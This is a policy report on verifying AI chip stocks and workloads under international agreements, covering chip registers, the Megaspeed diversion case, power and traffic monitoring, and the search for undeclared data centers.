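Leases and utility contracts offer an easy check on the number of chips a company declares. Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, rented 18 megawatts of capacity from one landlord, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. At about one kilowatt per H100, that is enough for roughly 18,000. If the company had declared 50,000 H100s at that address, a clerk could have rejected the entry without visiting the site.

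The owner's name is harder to check. The Wire China describes a case in which a man named Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 GPUs from Lenovo for around $160 million through a company called Hao Global. Lenovo says the buyer falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and the court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Checking a register against Lenovo's sales record would have confirmed the number of chips, but it would also have appeared to confirm the false story about who would use them. Owners can also spread chips across related companies, so a register should list directors and parent companies.

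Serial numbers make it possible to trace a single machine. In November 2026, reporters at Bloomberg News found a server rack's serial number in a loan filing in China, where a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The reporters typed the number into a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer, Taiwan's Gigabyte Technology, and a model name that matched a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. A few days later, Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack legally to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 as a sample unit.

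The trace did not require a signature from the chips. But the records cover only the start and end of the rack's journey, and how it got from Malaysia to Shanghai remains unclear. The trace also depended on luck, because the borrower had recorded a genuine serial number. Wccftech reports an earlier case in which users in China had purportedly forged their servers' serial numbers.

### The chip balance

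With these records, the verifying body can calculate a *chip balance*: chips made or imported, minus those exported, retired or counted at declared sites. The remainder is unaccounted for. For one country over one period,

*U* = *P* + *I* − *E* − *R* − *D*

where *P* is the number of chips produced, *I* imported, *E* exported, *R* retired and *D* counted at declared sites. Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium, and call the remainder "material unaccounted for".

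The number of chips unaccounted for will almost never be zero, even in an honest country. Suppose a country makes no chips and, in the register's first year, imports 200,000, exports 20,000, retires 5,000 and counts 150,000 at declared sites (these numbers are invented). That leaves a remainder of 25,000.

Delay probably explains most of the gap. If a chip spends an average of five weeks in customs, warehouses and installation before anyone declares it, about 200,000 × 5/52, or 19,000, chips are waiting to be declared at any moment. That leaves about 5,800 unexplained, or only about 1,900 if the average delay is six weeks.

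Scrapped chips add to the remainder when nobody reports them. If 2 percent of the 150,000 installed chips fail and operators discard them without reporting it, the remainder is 3,000 too high, and the error grows every year. Warranty replacements have the same effect, since customs records the new chip as an import while the removal of the broken one may go unrecorded. A clerk can also undercount by 64 chips by entering a 72-chip rack as an ordinary eight-chip server.

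If the errors in the four totals are independent of one another, they combine as

*σ*ᵤ = √(*σ*ᵢ² + *σ*ₑ² + *σ*ᵣ² + *σ*ₔ²)

where each *σ* is the typical size (standard deviation) of the error in one total. With errors of 2,000 in imports, 1,500 in the site count and 500 each in exports and retirements, the combined error is about 2,600. Suppose the body accepts a false alarm in 5 percent of balances. If the errors follow a bell curve, it should raise an alarm when the remainder, after allowing for delay, exceeds 1.645 × 2,600, or about 4,300 chips. A diversion would then have to reach about 8,500 chips for a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm.

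In this example, an average delay of five weeks would trigger the alarm but six weeks would not, so a country accused of diversion would argue that the average is six.

Tracking chips by serial number avoids most of this argument. Uranium often comes as powder or liquid, which inspectors have to weigh, but chips are separate objects. If the register matches them one by one, the body gets a list of the chips that nobody has declared and can ask their owners to produce them. Chips that were only delayed will turn up over the following weeks, and the body can then investigate the rest without guessing the average delay.

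### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

The best-known attempt at such a balance concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It rented computing power to clients including the Chinese company Alibaba. US rules allowed this at the time as long as the chips stayed outside China. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg found in customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia that Megaspeed had imported around 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equal to some 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, according to a Bloomberg figure quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

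The difference is 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports. Epoch AI estimates that they have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because most of them seem to be newer Blackwell chips.

Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 Blackwell chips in November 2025 alone. If they arrived after Nvidia had finished counting, they explain about a third of the gap. The article also says the biggest discrepancy was in Bianca boards, circuit boards with Blackwell chips on them. An Nvidia official said that after Bloomberg asked about the discrepancy, Nvidia went to separate Megaspeed warehouses and confirmed that some of these boards were there. The official declined to say how many.

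| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Imported into Malaysia and Indonesia through November 2025 | at least 136,000 |
| Catalogued by Nvidia at Megaspeed's sites | about 86,000 |
| First remainder | about 50,000 |
| Arrivals in November 2025, if the count came earlier | 17,544 |
| Remainder after those arrivals | about 32,500 |
| Boards in warehouses | not disclosed |
| Failed, returned or lawfully re-exported chips | not disclosed |

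The two undisclosed numbers could account for all of the remaining 32,500 chips or for hardly any. Lawful re-export looks like a small part of the answer. Malaysia's trade ministry says that since July 2025 anyone exporting or re-exporting high-performance American AI chips has needed a permit, and that it never gave one to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary there, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. (The Rakyat Post, by contrast, reports that the government admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips.)

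The gap does show that Nvidia's site visits had not covered everything Megaspeed imported. In November 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson said the visits had confirmed that the GPUs shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". If the customs total is right, a count of 86,000 was too low to support that claim. Nvidia already had reason for doubt, having put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later testified that it did this after a visit where Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia's staff to look into some of the boxes.

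The November shipment arrived five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel indicated in testimony that the company may not have told its assembly partners that it had blocked Megaspeed. A shared register would have shown the assembler this before the racks left.

The gap does not show that any chips reached China or, if any did, who moved them. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate allows for Megaspeed having diverted none. The Shanghai rack doesn't settle the question either. Shanghai Shuoyao says it was one of Megaspeed's service providers, but Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed directly diverted chips to the data center.

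Evidence from Indonesia is more suggestive. Police there searched premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026 and found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no GPUs. The source is an unnamed Indonesian official, who told The Straits Times that investigators believe much of Megaspeed's hardware went on to China, possibly by private jet (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026)). A site without GPUs is consistent with that account, but also with a project that never installed its chips.

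Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Nvidia's position has become more cautious. International Business Times UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'* reports that Huang told Bloomberg in October 2026 that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one", and that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged this claim when he testified under oath on 3 December. At the same hearing, Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had done so, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

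The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and several related companies on its trade blacklist. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating. By early December 2026, none of these investigations had led to charges against Megaspeed.

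A full count could settle much of this dispute. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. The result would be convincing if the firm matched every serial number with the assemblers' shipping lists and let outsiders switch on a random sample of the machines. A total alone would be much less useful, because the dispute is about which chips are where.

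The census has also become harder. Bridge Data Centres, a landlord, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February 2026, and another landlord, DayOne, told its banks that it would end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days. Any servers in those buildings presumably have to move or change hands. Without a record of these transfers, Nvidia's count of 86,000 becomes less useful every month for locating the chips.

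### Owners are easier to find than buildings

Worldwide, far more frontier AI chips have been traced to an owner than to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips (78 percent) to the company that owns them, but identified facilities holding only about 3 million (15 percent). At least 12.7 million chips therefore have a known owner but no known building.

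Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

The total of 20.2 million chips is probably already out of date, because factories have shipped many more since the end of 2025. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that 660,000 H100e was roughly 3 percent of the world's computing stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 22 million H100e. That number is close to the total, but it measures computing power rather than the number of chips.

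Ownership is easier to establish than location because a sale leaves a record with both buyer and seller, and large companies report their revenue and spending to shareholders. Ownership also changes only when someone sells the chip, while the chip can move overnight. Financial reports rarely help with location. Nvidia broke down its revenue by billing location until November 2025, then switched to the location of its direct customers' headquarters. Neither shows where the chips are. Many owners, like Megaspeed, also rent space for their servers in other companies' buildings.

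The 15 percent is a poor guide to what a government could achieve. Epoch AI worked from public documents and satellite images, and looked only for facilities large enough to confirm that way. A verifying body with legal powers could ask the owners of the 12.7 million chips for addresses and check the answers against leases and electricity contracts. It would have to find chips with no known owner through sales records, informants or a search for undeclared buildings.

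### Does compulsory reporting work?

A mandatory register lists only the operators who comply. Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report figures such as their energy and water use every year, with an exemption for sites that serve only defense or civil protection. Operators don't have to list their chips or serial numbers, which a chip register would need. The threshold also excludes small sites, and one just below it could run several hundred H100s.

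Customs declarations can be used to measure how much goes unreported, because a shipment between two countries should appear in the statistics of both. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, about 16 percent of the Chinese figure.

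The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but doesn't prove it. Two customs offices may classify the same machine differently, and goods that only pass through a port may appear in one country's statistics and not in the other's. "Server" also covers many machines without restricted chips. Even so, a register that relied on Malaysian export declarations alone would have missed most of this trade. Adding the Chinese import figures would have exposed the gap for investigators to examine. The comparison works only if both countries report their figures honestly, and a government that wanted the chips could stop publishing its own.

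Vague records also limit this kind of matching. C4ADS (2026), a research group, studied six months of government trade records for signs of diverted chips. It could count only the chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Customs offices could reduce the problem cheaply by requiring every declaration to list the chip model, quantity and serial numbers.

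### What survives a stolen root key

If software marks each chip in a register as present after its daily attestation, none of these entries can be trusted after a theft of the root key. Operators and regulators will be tempted to automate the register this way.

Production counts, invoices, shipping papers, customs declarations, warranty files and leases remain usable after a chip's built-in controls are broken, because people at several companies and agencies wrote them without relying on the chip. These records are as reliable as before, but false buyers and forged serial numbers are still a problem.

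Automatic entries do the most damage when they feed into *D*, the number of chips counted at declared sites. Suppose a register had counted Megaspeed's chips by attestation, and someone with the stolen key had forged replies for 50,000 absent chips, using the serial numbers on the import papers. *D* would have risen from 86,000 to 136,000, and the remainder would have been zero. The balance should therefore include only chips that inspectors have counted in person or covered with a random sample. Inspectors can still use attestation to decide which sites to visit first, as long as the keys are secure.

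The register should also store the source and date of every entry and be copied regularly to machines that neither the chipmaker nor the operators can alter. If investigators can show that the theft happened in March, the body can still rely on the automatic entries from before March. If they can't date it, the body has to start from the last physical count at each site and update it using shipping and disposal records. For a site that inspectors have never visited, it has only the sales and delivery records, but these still show how many chips to look for.

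## What do power, cooling and network measurements show at a declared site?

A verifying body can use an electricity meter to detect running chips that an operator has left off its list, because every running chip draws power, declared or not. The meter keeps recording between inspections, and a stolen key doesn't change the reading.

A power meter gives a rough upper limit on how many chips are running. Its readings are much weaker evidence of what the chips compute. To learn that, a verifying body would probably also have to record traffic between machines.

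### From megawatts to chips

A site's meter covers more than its AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of data centers, breaks the total into factors. Servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. Other computing equipment in the building adds to the load, and cooling and electrical losses come on top. The number of chips running at full power is therefore

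*N* = *P* / (*p* × *s* × *k*)

*P* is the metered power of the whole facility, and *p* is the power of one chip. The factor *s* is the power of all computing equipment divided by the power of the AI chips alone. The factor *k*, known as the power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the power of the whole facility divided by the power of all computing equipment.

To get an upper limit on *N*, the verifying body should use the lowest values of *p*, *s* and *k* it considers possible. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI uses 1.74 for *s* when it lacks a data sheet for the server, which gives about 1.22 kilowatts per chip. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 for *k* in 2025. A slightly lower value of 1.07 brings the total to 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.

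On that figure, a site that declares 50,000 H100s should draw about 65 megawatts at full load. If it regularly draws 80, something undeclared is running. But if the verifying body can estimate the number of chips from power draw only to within 3 percent, it has to accept any reading up to about 67 megawatts. The extra 2 megawatts could run about 1,500 undeclared chips.

Three percent is optimistic unless someone has calibrated the conversion at the site. For ordinary operators, Epoch AI assumes a *k* of 1.4 at peak load, which would put an H100 at 1.7 kilowatts, so a reading of 65 megawatts would imply 38,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of one kilowatt per H100e would imply 65,000 from the same reading. An inspector could narrow the range by having the operator run all declared chips at full load on a known task while both sides read the meter.

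Even after calibration, several things widen the error:

- **Mixed chip generations.** Suppose a newer chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the overhead (an invented figure). The same 65 megawatts could then run 50,000 H100s, 32,500 newer chips or any mixture. If each newer chip does the work of 2.2 H100s, roughly Epoch AI's ratio for Megaspeed's missing chips, the 32,500 would supply about 72,000 H100e.
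- **Idle chips.** If an idle chip and its share of the server draw 0.3 kilowatts (also invented), 10,000 idle chips free up 10 megawatts. That could run 7,700 undeclared H100s without raising the total. The operator would need to declare how busy the chips are, and someone would need to check.
- **Lower power settings.** Operators can cap a chip's power. If every chip and its overhead drew 10 percent less, 65 megawatts would run about 55,600 of them.
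- **On-site generators.** A meter at the grid connection misses electricity from a gas turbine behind it. Epoch AI notes that operators often size their backup generators to carry the whole site, so the verifying body should put its meters on the cables that feed the server halls.

Cooling measurements give a second estimate of a site's power use. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so flow and temperature sensors on the cooling pipes would also detect power supplied by a hidden generator. To remove 65 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C, a site must pump about 1,550 liters a second (calculated here).

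Low readings are harder to interpret than high ones, because they could mean either that chips have been removed or that customer demand has fallen. An operator who removed chips could also keep the readings up by running electric heaters. Meters therefore complement physical counts, which are good at finding missing chips.

### Counting fans from above

If an operator won't allow meters, satellite images give a much rougher estimate of power use. AI data centers produce so much heat that most have cooling equipment outdoors, usually rectangular units with visible fans. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment, counts the units, and measures features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then estimates cooling capacity from these features. Since the equipment also removes heat from lighting and power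 supplies, Epoch AI divides the result by an overhead factor to estimate the power of the computing equipment.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and its model estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts using standard conversions.

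Most estimates are less accurate than this. Based on the specifications, true capacity could be up to twice or half the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of it. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those comparisons, so its predictions may be less accurate for new sites. Epoch AI's additional analysis suggests that an estimate of computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time.

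A factor of 1.4 either way from 65 megawatts gives a range of 46 to 91 megawatts, enough for about 36,000 to 70,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. A satellite image could therefore expose an operator who declared 50,000 chips and built for 150,000, but would rarely expose one who built for 60,000.

The type of equipment matters a great deal. Epoch AI first took the coolers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. They turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, and the model doesn't cover them. Fans also show what a site could cool, so a half-empty building looks the same as a full one. (The same images can help in a search for undeclared sites, where even a rough estimate is useful.)

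### How much computation fits in the power budget

Even a perfect count of running chips wouldn't show how much work they do. Multiplying 8-bit numbers takes less energy than multiplying 16-bit ones, and the energy used also depends on the chip's voltage and the values of the numbers, all of which the operator controls.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation this freedom allows. It assumes a perfect meter and an operator who runs the declared work but adds other work. Its measure, *β*, is the largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't rule out, as a fraction of all the work the machine could do in the declared number format. *β* is the smaller of two limits.

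The energy limit is

*β*ₑ = *h*(*r*ₕ − *r*ₗ)/*r*꜀ + Δ*E*/(*r*꜀*C*)

Here *h* is the fraction of the machine's capacity *C* that the declared work uses. An honest declared operation may use anywhere between *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ of energy, and *r*꜀ is the least energy a hidden operation can use. Δ*E* is the uncertainty in the energy that goes to everything except computing. A cheat runs the declared work with as little energy as possible and uses the energy saved for hidden work.

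Time is the other limit on hidden work. The declared work leaves a fraction 1 − *h* of the period free, and hidden work may run in a format *γ* times faster, so it can't exceed *γ*(1 − *h*).

In an invented example, declared work fills half the machine's capacity. Each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, each hidden operation uses 0.5, and all other energy use is known exactly. Energy then limits hidden work to 0.5 × 0.4/0.5, or 0.4 of the machine's capacity. If hidden operations run twice as fast as declared ones, time limits hidden work to 1.0. The lower limit applies, so the operator could hide work equal to 40 percent of the machine's capacity.

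Using measurements from Nvidia's A100, an older chip, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format. This bound combines the worst value of each quantity, and a real schedule may not be able to reach them all at once. But a schedule designed to match the energy of honest work still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity.

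The bound becomes useful only when the verifying body knows more than the power draw. In the most restricted case, which included rerunning the declared work under observed operating conditions, *β* fell to 0.059. If that carried over to a site with 50,000 chips, the operator could hide the full-time work of about 2,950 of them. The extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that power measurements should be combined with some way of checking the declared work.

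### Telling training from inference

Many proposed agreements would restrict training, in which developers adjust a model's internal numbers, but place few limits on inference, the running of a finished model. The verifying body would then need to know whether a chip is doing training or inference.

Power measurements can help distinguish training from inference because the two look different on a fast sensor. Inference consists of forward passes, which run data through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and an optimizer update, which makes the changes. The update mostly moves data in memory, so power briefly dips.

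The easiest measurements to take come from the chip's own counters. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads when the classifier had seen no examples of the disguise. When the operator owns the hardware, the method works only if the operator can't falsify the counters, and the verifying body can't rely on that once the firmware-signing key has leaked.

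A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They ran 17 AI models in training and inference, along with 25 non-AI workloads, and made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. It did nearly as well with 1/256 of the samples, so a real installation could use simpler equipment.

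Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, depending on the AI model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip from the optimizer update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, and a cheat who needs two or three times as many chip-hours is easier to catch by other means.

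Both studies trained their classifiers on examples of forbidden work, so they may miss forbidden work that is disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that uses only examples of permitted work. The verifier records the current that the operator's own chips draw during that work, and later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different.

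Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model. Monitoring software scored how unusual each five-second stretch was compared with inference and idling, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches were unusual enough. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

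The rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours is for a single chip. At that rate, sensors on 50,000 chips would raise about 136,000 false alarms a day, and sensors on a random sample of 150 would raise about 400. These totals are this report's own calculations, from a rate based on one event. A verifying body would have to require longer or repeated alarms before sending anyone to investigate. That should be acceptable, since a useful training run lasts much longer than a few seconds.

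The method also depends on a reference recording that includes idling and contains no hidden training. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, so a verifier would notice that mistake at once. But if the operator secretly trains while the inspectors record, the monitor may later miss hidden training, and nothing would alert the verifier. A test with known training exposes some of these failures but not all. The inspectors should therefore control the machine and its software while they record, much as they do when they test a chip.

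A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler than a sensor on every server. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls at the same rate. That frequency drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so the pattern is hard to find with a test for one fixed frequency.

To follow the drift, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, borrowed a technique from sonar. Their software cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

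*V* = (1/*N*) max [Σ *L*(*f*ⱼ, *j*) − Σ |*f*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ₋₁|]

*N* is the number of frames, *L* is how far frequency *f* stands out in frame *j* on a logarithmic scale, and the second sum penalizes jumps between frequencies, counted in steps of about 0.06 hertz. Training produces a strong line whose frequency drifts slowly, so it scores high. Inference spreads its power over many frequencies, so no path scores well.

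In simulations, this caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in a five-minute window, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. An ordinary billing meter is too slow because it typically records one value every 15 or 30 minutes.

Of eight ways to disguise training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid much of it. The most effective version avoided detection in 73 percent of five-minute windows, but a test that combined the windows over a full day caught 87 percent of such runs, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. In small experiments, training disguised this way needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

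These figures are close to a statement of assurance, but nobody has confirmed them at a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues generated all the power traces with a model, and they built the model's inference part themselves without checking it against measured traces. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents, also has a training-like rhythm. Batteries that smooth the site's power could hide the rhythm, and operators may install them for the sake of the grid. The verifying body would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

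Network traffic should distinguish training from inference at least as well, because training moves far more data between servers. But nobody seems to have published a comparable accuracy figure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the analysis of traffic between chips as an open research problem. Most work on networks instead aims to record traffic and check samples of it.

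### Recording traffic and recomputing a sample

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes such a scheme in detail. The scheme relies on hashes, which are short numbers calculated from data. Nobody can work backward from a hash to the data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. An operator who hands over a hash has therefore committed to the data without revealing it.

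1. **Tap the cable.** The monitors divide the servers into groups and place a tap on every cable that connects a group to the outside. A simple glass splitter copies the light in the fiber, so the original traffic continues undisturbed.
2. **Commit to the record.** The tap turns the traffic into hashes and sends only these to the verifier. The operator receives the same hashes, checks that the tap has sent nothing else, and keeps the traffic itself.
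3. **Write a log.** The operator records which task produced each stretch of traffic, for example a particular model answering a particular request.
4. **Pick random entries.** Days or months later, the verifier chooses some hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data. The operator can't rewrite the record at this point because the verifier already has the hashes.
5. **Recompute them.** Isolated computers inside the data center check the data against the hashes, run the declared model on the same input and compare the outputs.
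6. **Release a verdict.** The computers report only whether the entry passed, and only if they agree with one another.

Suppose the operator sends training data out of the building and logs it as a chatbot's answer. If the verifier picks that entry, the operator has to hand over the original bytes, which the declared model won't produce. As with chips, if 0.1 percent of the entries are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

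Recomputation must give the same answer each time, which is difficult because chips round their results differently when they add the same numbers in a different order. The operator therefore has to log the chip model, the software versions, the exact model, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. The paper's author has reproduced results exactly for one model with 4 billion parameters. In larger systems, a mismatch might come from cheating, a faulty chip or a bug, so the parties need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

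A tap also misses work that never crosses it. A group of servers could train a model internally for weeks and send out nothing unusual. To catch this, the verifier has to compare the chip-hours that the declared work needed with the chip-hours available. Baker and colleagues propose combining the two checks, with power meters or similar sensors to estimate the total chip-hours. The power bound holds only if the declared work really ran, which recomputation can check.

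The scheme suits inference better than training. For inference, a group can be as small as a few hundred chips, and the traffic that leaves it is mostly text. A large training run spreads over many groups, so the verifier would have to tap either the boundary around the whole cluster or the very fast links inside it.

### Bandwidth limits and memory wipes

A verifying body could try to make training impractical instead of finding out what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry text, but servers exchange much more data than that during training. The paper describes this as one of the more promising options, partly because inspectors would not need to see any of the operator's code.

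*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal essay on these restraints, estimates how low the limit could go. Google processed about 480 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a month with roughly 3 million H100e, which works out to some 6,000 tokens, or about 20 kilobytes, a second for a rack with 100 H100e. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would therefore leave room for inference. Training updates can be 10 gigabytes each. Sending one takes a fortieth of a second at the 400 gigabytes a second of today's fast links, but about 28 hours at 100 kilobytes a second (calculated here).

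Unfortunately, developers can reorganize training so that it needs much less communication, and the essay's author expects that bandwidth limits alone would hardly slow it. The author would be confident of a substantial slowdown only if verifiers also achieved at least one of the following:

- account for more than 95 percent of the servers' computation or memory with declared work
- wipe the servers' memory every few minutes
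- recompute outputs so accurately that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry hidden data

When the essay appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. Recomputation left about 1 percent of the traffic unexplained, 100 times the allowed share. The author later became more optimistic about both recomputation and proving what a server holds in memory.

Memory wipes would erase a partly trained model before the operator could use it. The verifier sends a random starting number, and the server uses it to generate enough random data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen positions and times the replies. Generating the data again takes longer than reading it from memory, so a quick and correct reply shows that the random data has replaced whatever was in memory before. Afterward, the operator reloads the approved model.

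The wipe has to be almost complete, because a 1-gigabyte model takes up only about 0.005 percent of the memory in a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each. The *System overview* paper estimates that a wipe would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. Wiping every few minutes is therefore not feasible for now, but an occasional wipe might still be useful, for instance before inspectors record a reference or test chips.

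### What the verifying body trusts instead of the root key

None of these methods needs a signature from the AI chip, but each depends on something else.

| Method | How ready it is | What the verifying body has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Power and heat meters | Industrial meters are on sale; each site needs its own calibration | Its meters cover every power feed and cooling pipe |
| Current sensors on chips | Tests on single H200s | The sensor stays on the right cable, and the reference recording is clean |
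| Detecting training at the building's meter | Simulations only | Nothing smooths the power before it reaches the meter |
| Taps and recomputation | Many parts exist, but nobody has built and attacked a complete system | No traffic bypasses the taps, and its own checking computer is sound |
| Bandwidth limits | About a year of preparation, according to the essay | No undeclared cable or radio link connects the servers |
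| Memory wipes | Early experiments | It knows how much memory each server has, and no other machine answers in its place |

Taps and checking computers also contain chips, so a verifier could still be relying on another manufacturer's root key. The *System overview* paper describes a design meant to avoid this, in which the two sides never have to trust the same processor. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a checking computer from a different supply chain. All three computers receive the same data, and no result leaves until they agree. The only parts both sides must trust are simple ones without software, such as the glass splitters, which they can examine under a microscope. A single stolen key would then not be enough to forge a result, although a flaw common to all three computers might be.

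Physical security takes over much of the root key's role. Someone has to make sure that no cable bypasses a tap and that nobody has moved a sensor. An operator might also try to pass data through radio signals or the power lines. According to the paper, it is realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress. For the next few years, a verifying body should probably treat an alarm from these instruments as a reason to send inspectors, but it should not treat a lack of alarms as proof of compliance.

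## Could a data center that nobody declared be found?

Meters, taps and inspectors can cover only the sites that the verifying body knows about. Once someone has broken a chip's built-in controls, its owner can run it anywhere with power and cooling, and has little reason to do banned work at a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the verifying body can't find undeclared sites, it monitors only the chips that owners are willing to show.

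Whether a search succeeds depends mostly on the size of the site. A data center that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, is probably recognizable from space if nobody has tried hard to hide it, though the evidence for that threshold is thin. A site one hundredth of that size looks like any other commercial building, and the verifying body would usually need an informant or a paper trail to find it.

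### What gives a data center away

Most of the visible signs of a data center come from its heavy electricity use and the heat this produces. Epoch AI identifies AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and the substations that connect them to the grid. Estimating the number of chips from the cooling equipment is difficult, as described above, but finding a data center only requires spotting the equipment.

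The table lists the main signs. Some entries are inferred from who normally holds the information.

| Sign | Who can observe it without the host's consent | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant, generators, substation | Anyone with good satellite images | Factories, hospitals, large offices |
| Waste heat | Owners of infrared satellites | Industry that runs around the clock |
| Steady electrical load | Hardly anyone, because the utility holds the records | Smelters, paper mills, cold stores, cryptocurrency mines |
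| Construction | Anyone with satellite images; journalists and local residents | Other large building projects |
| Staff | Intelligence agencies, or anyone a worker chooses to tell | Lawful data centers |
| Purchases | Foreign suppliers, their banks, customs offices in exporting countries | Lawful data centers, other industrial buyers |
| Noise and vibration | Only someone with sensors close to the site | Other heavy machinery |

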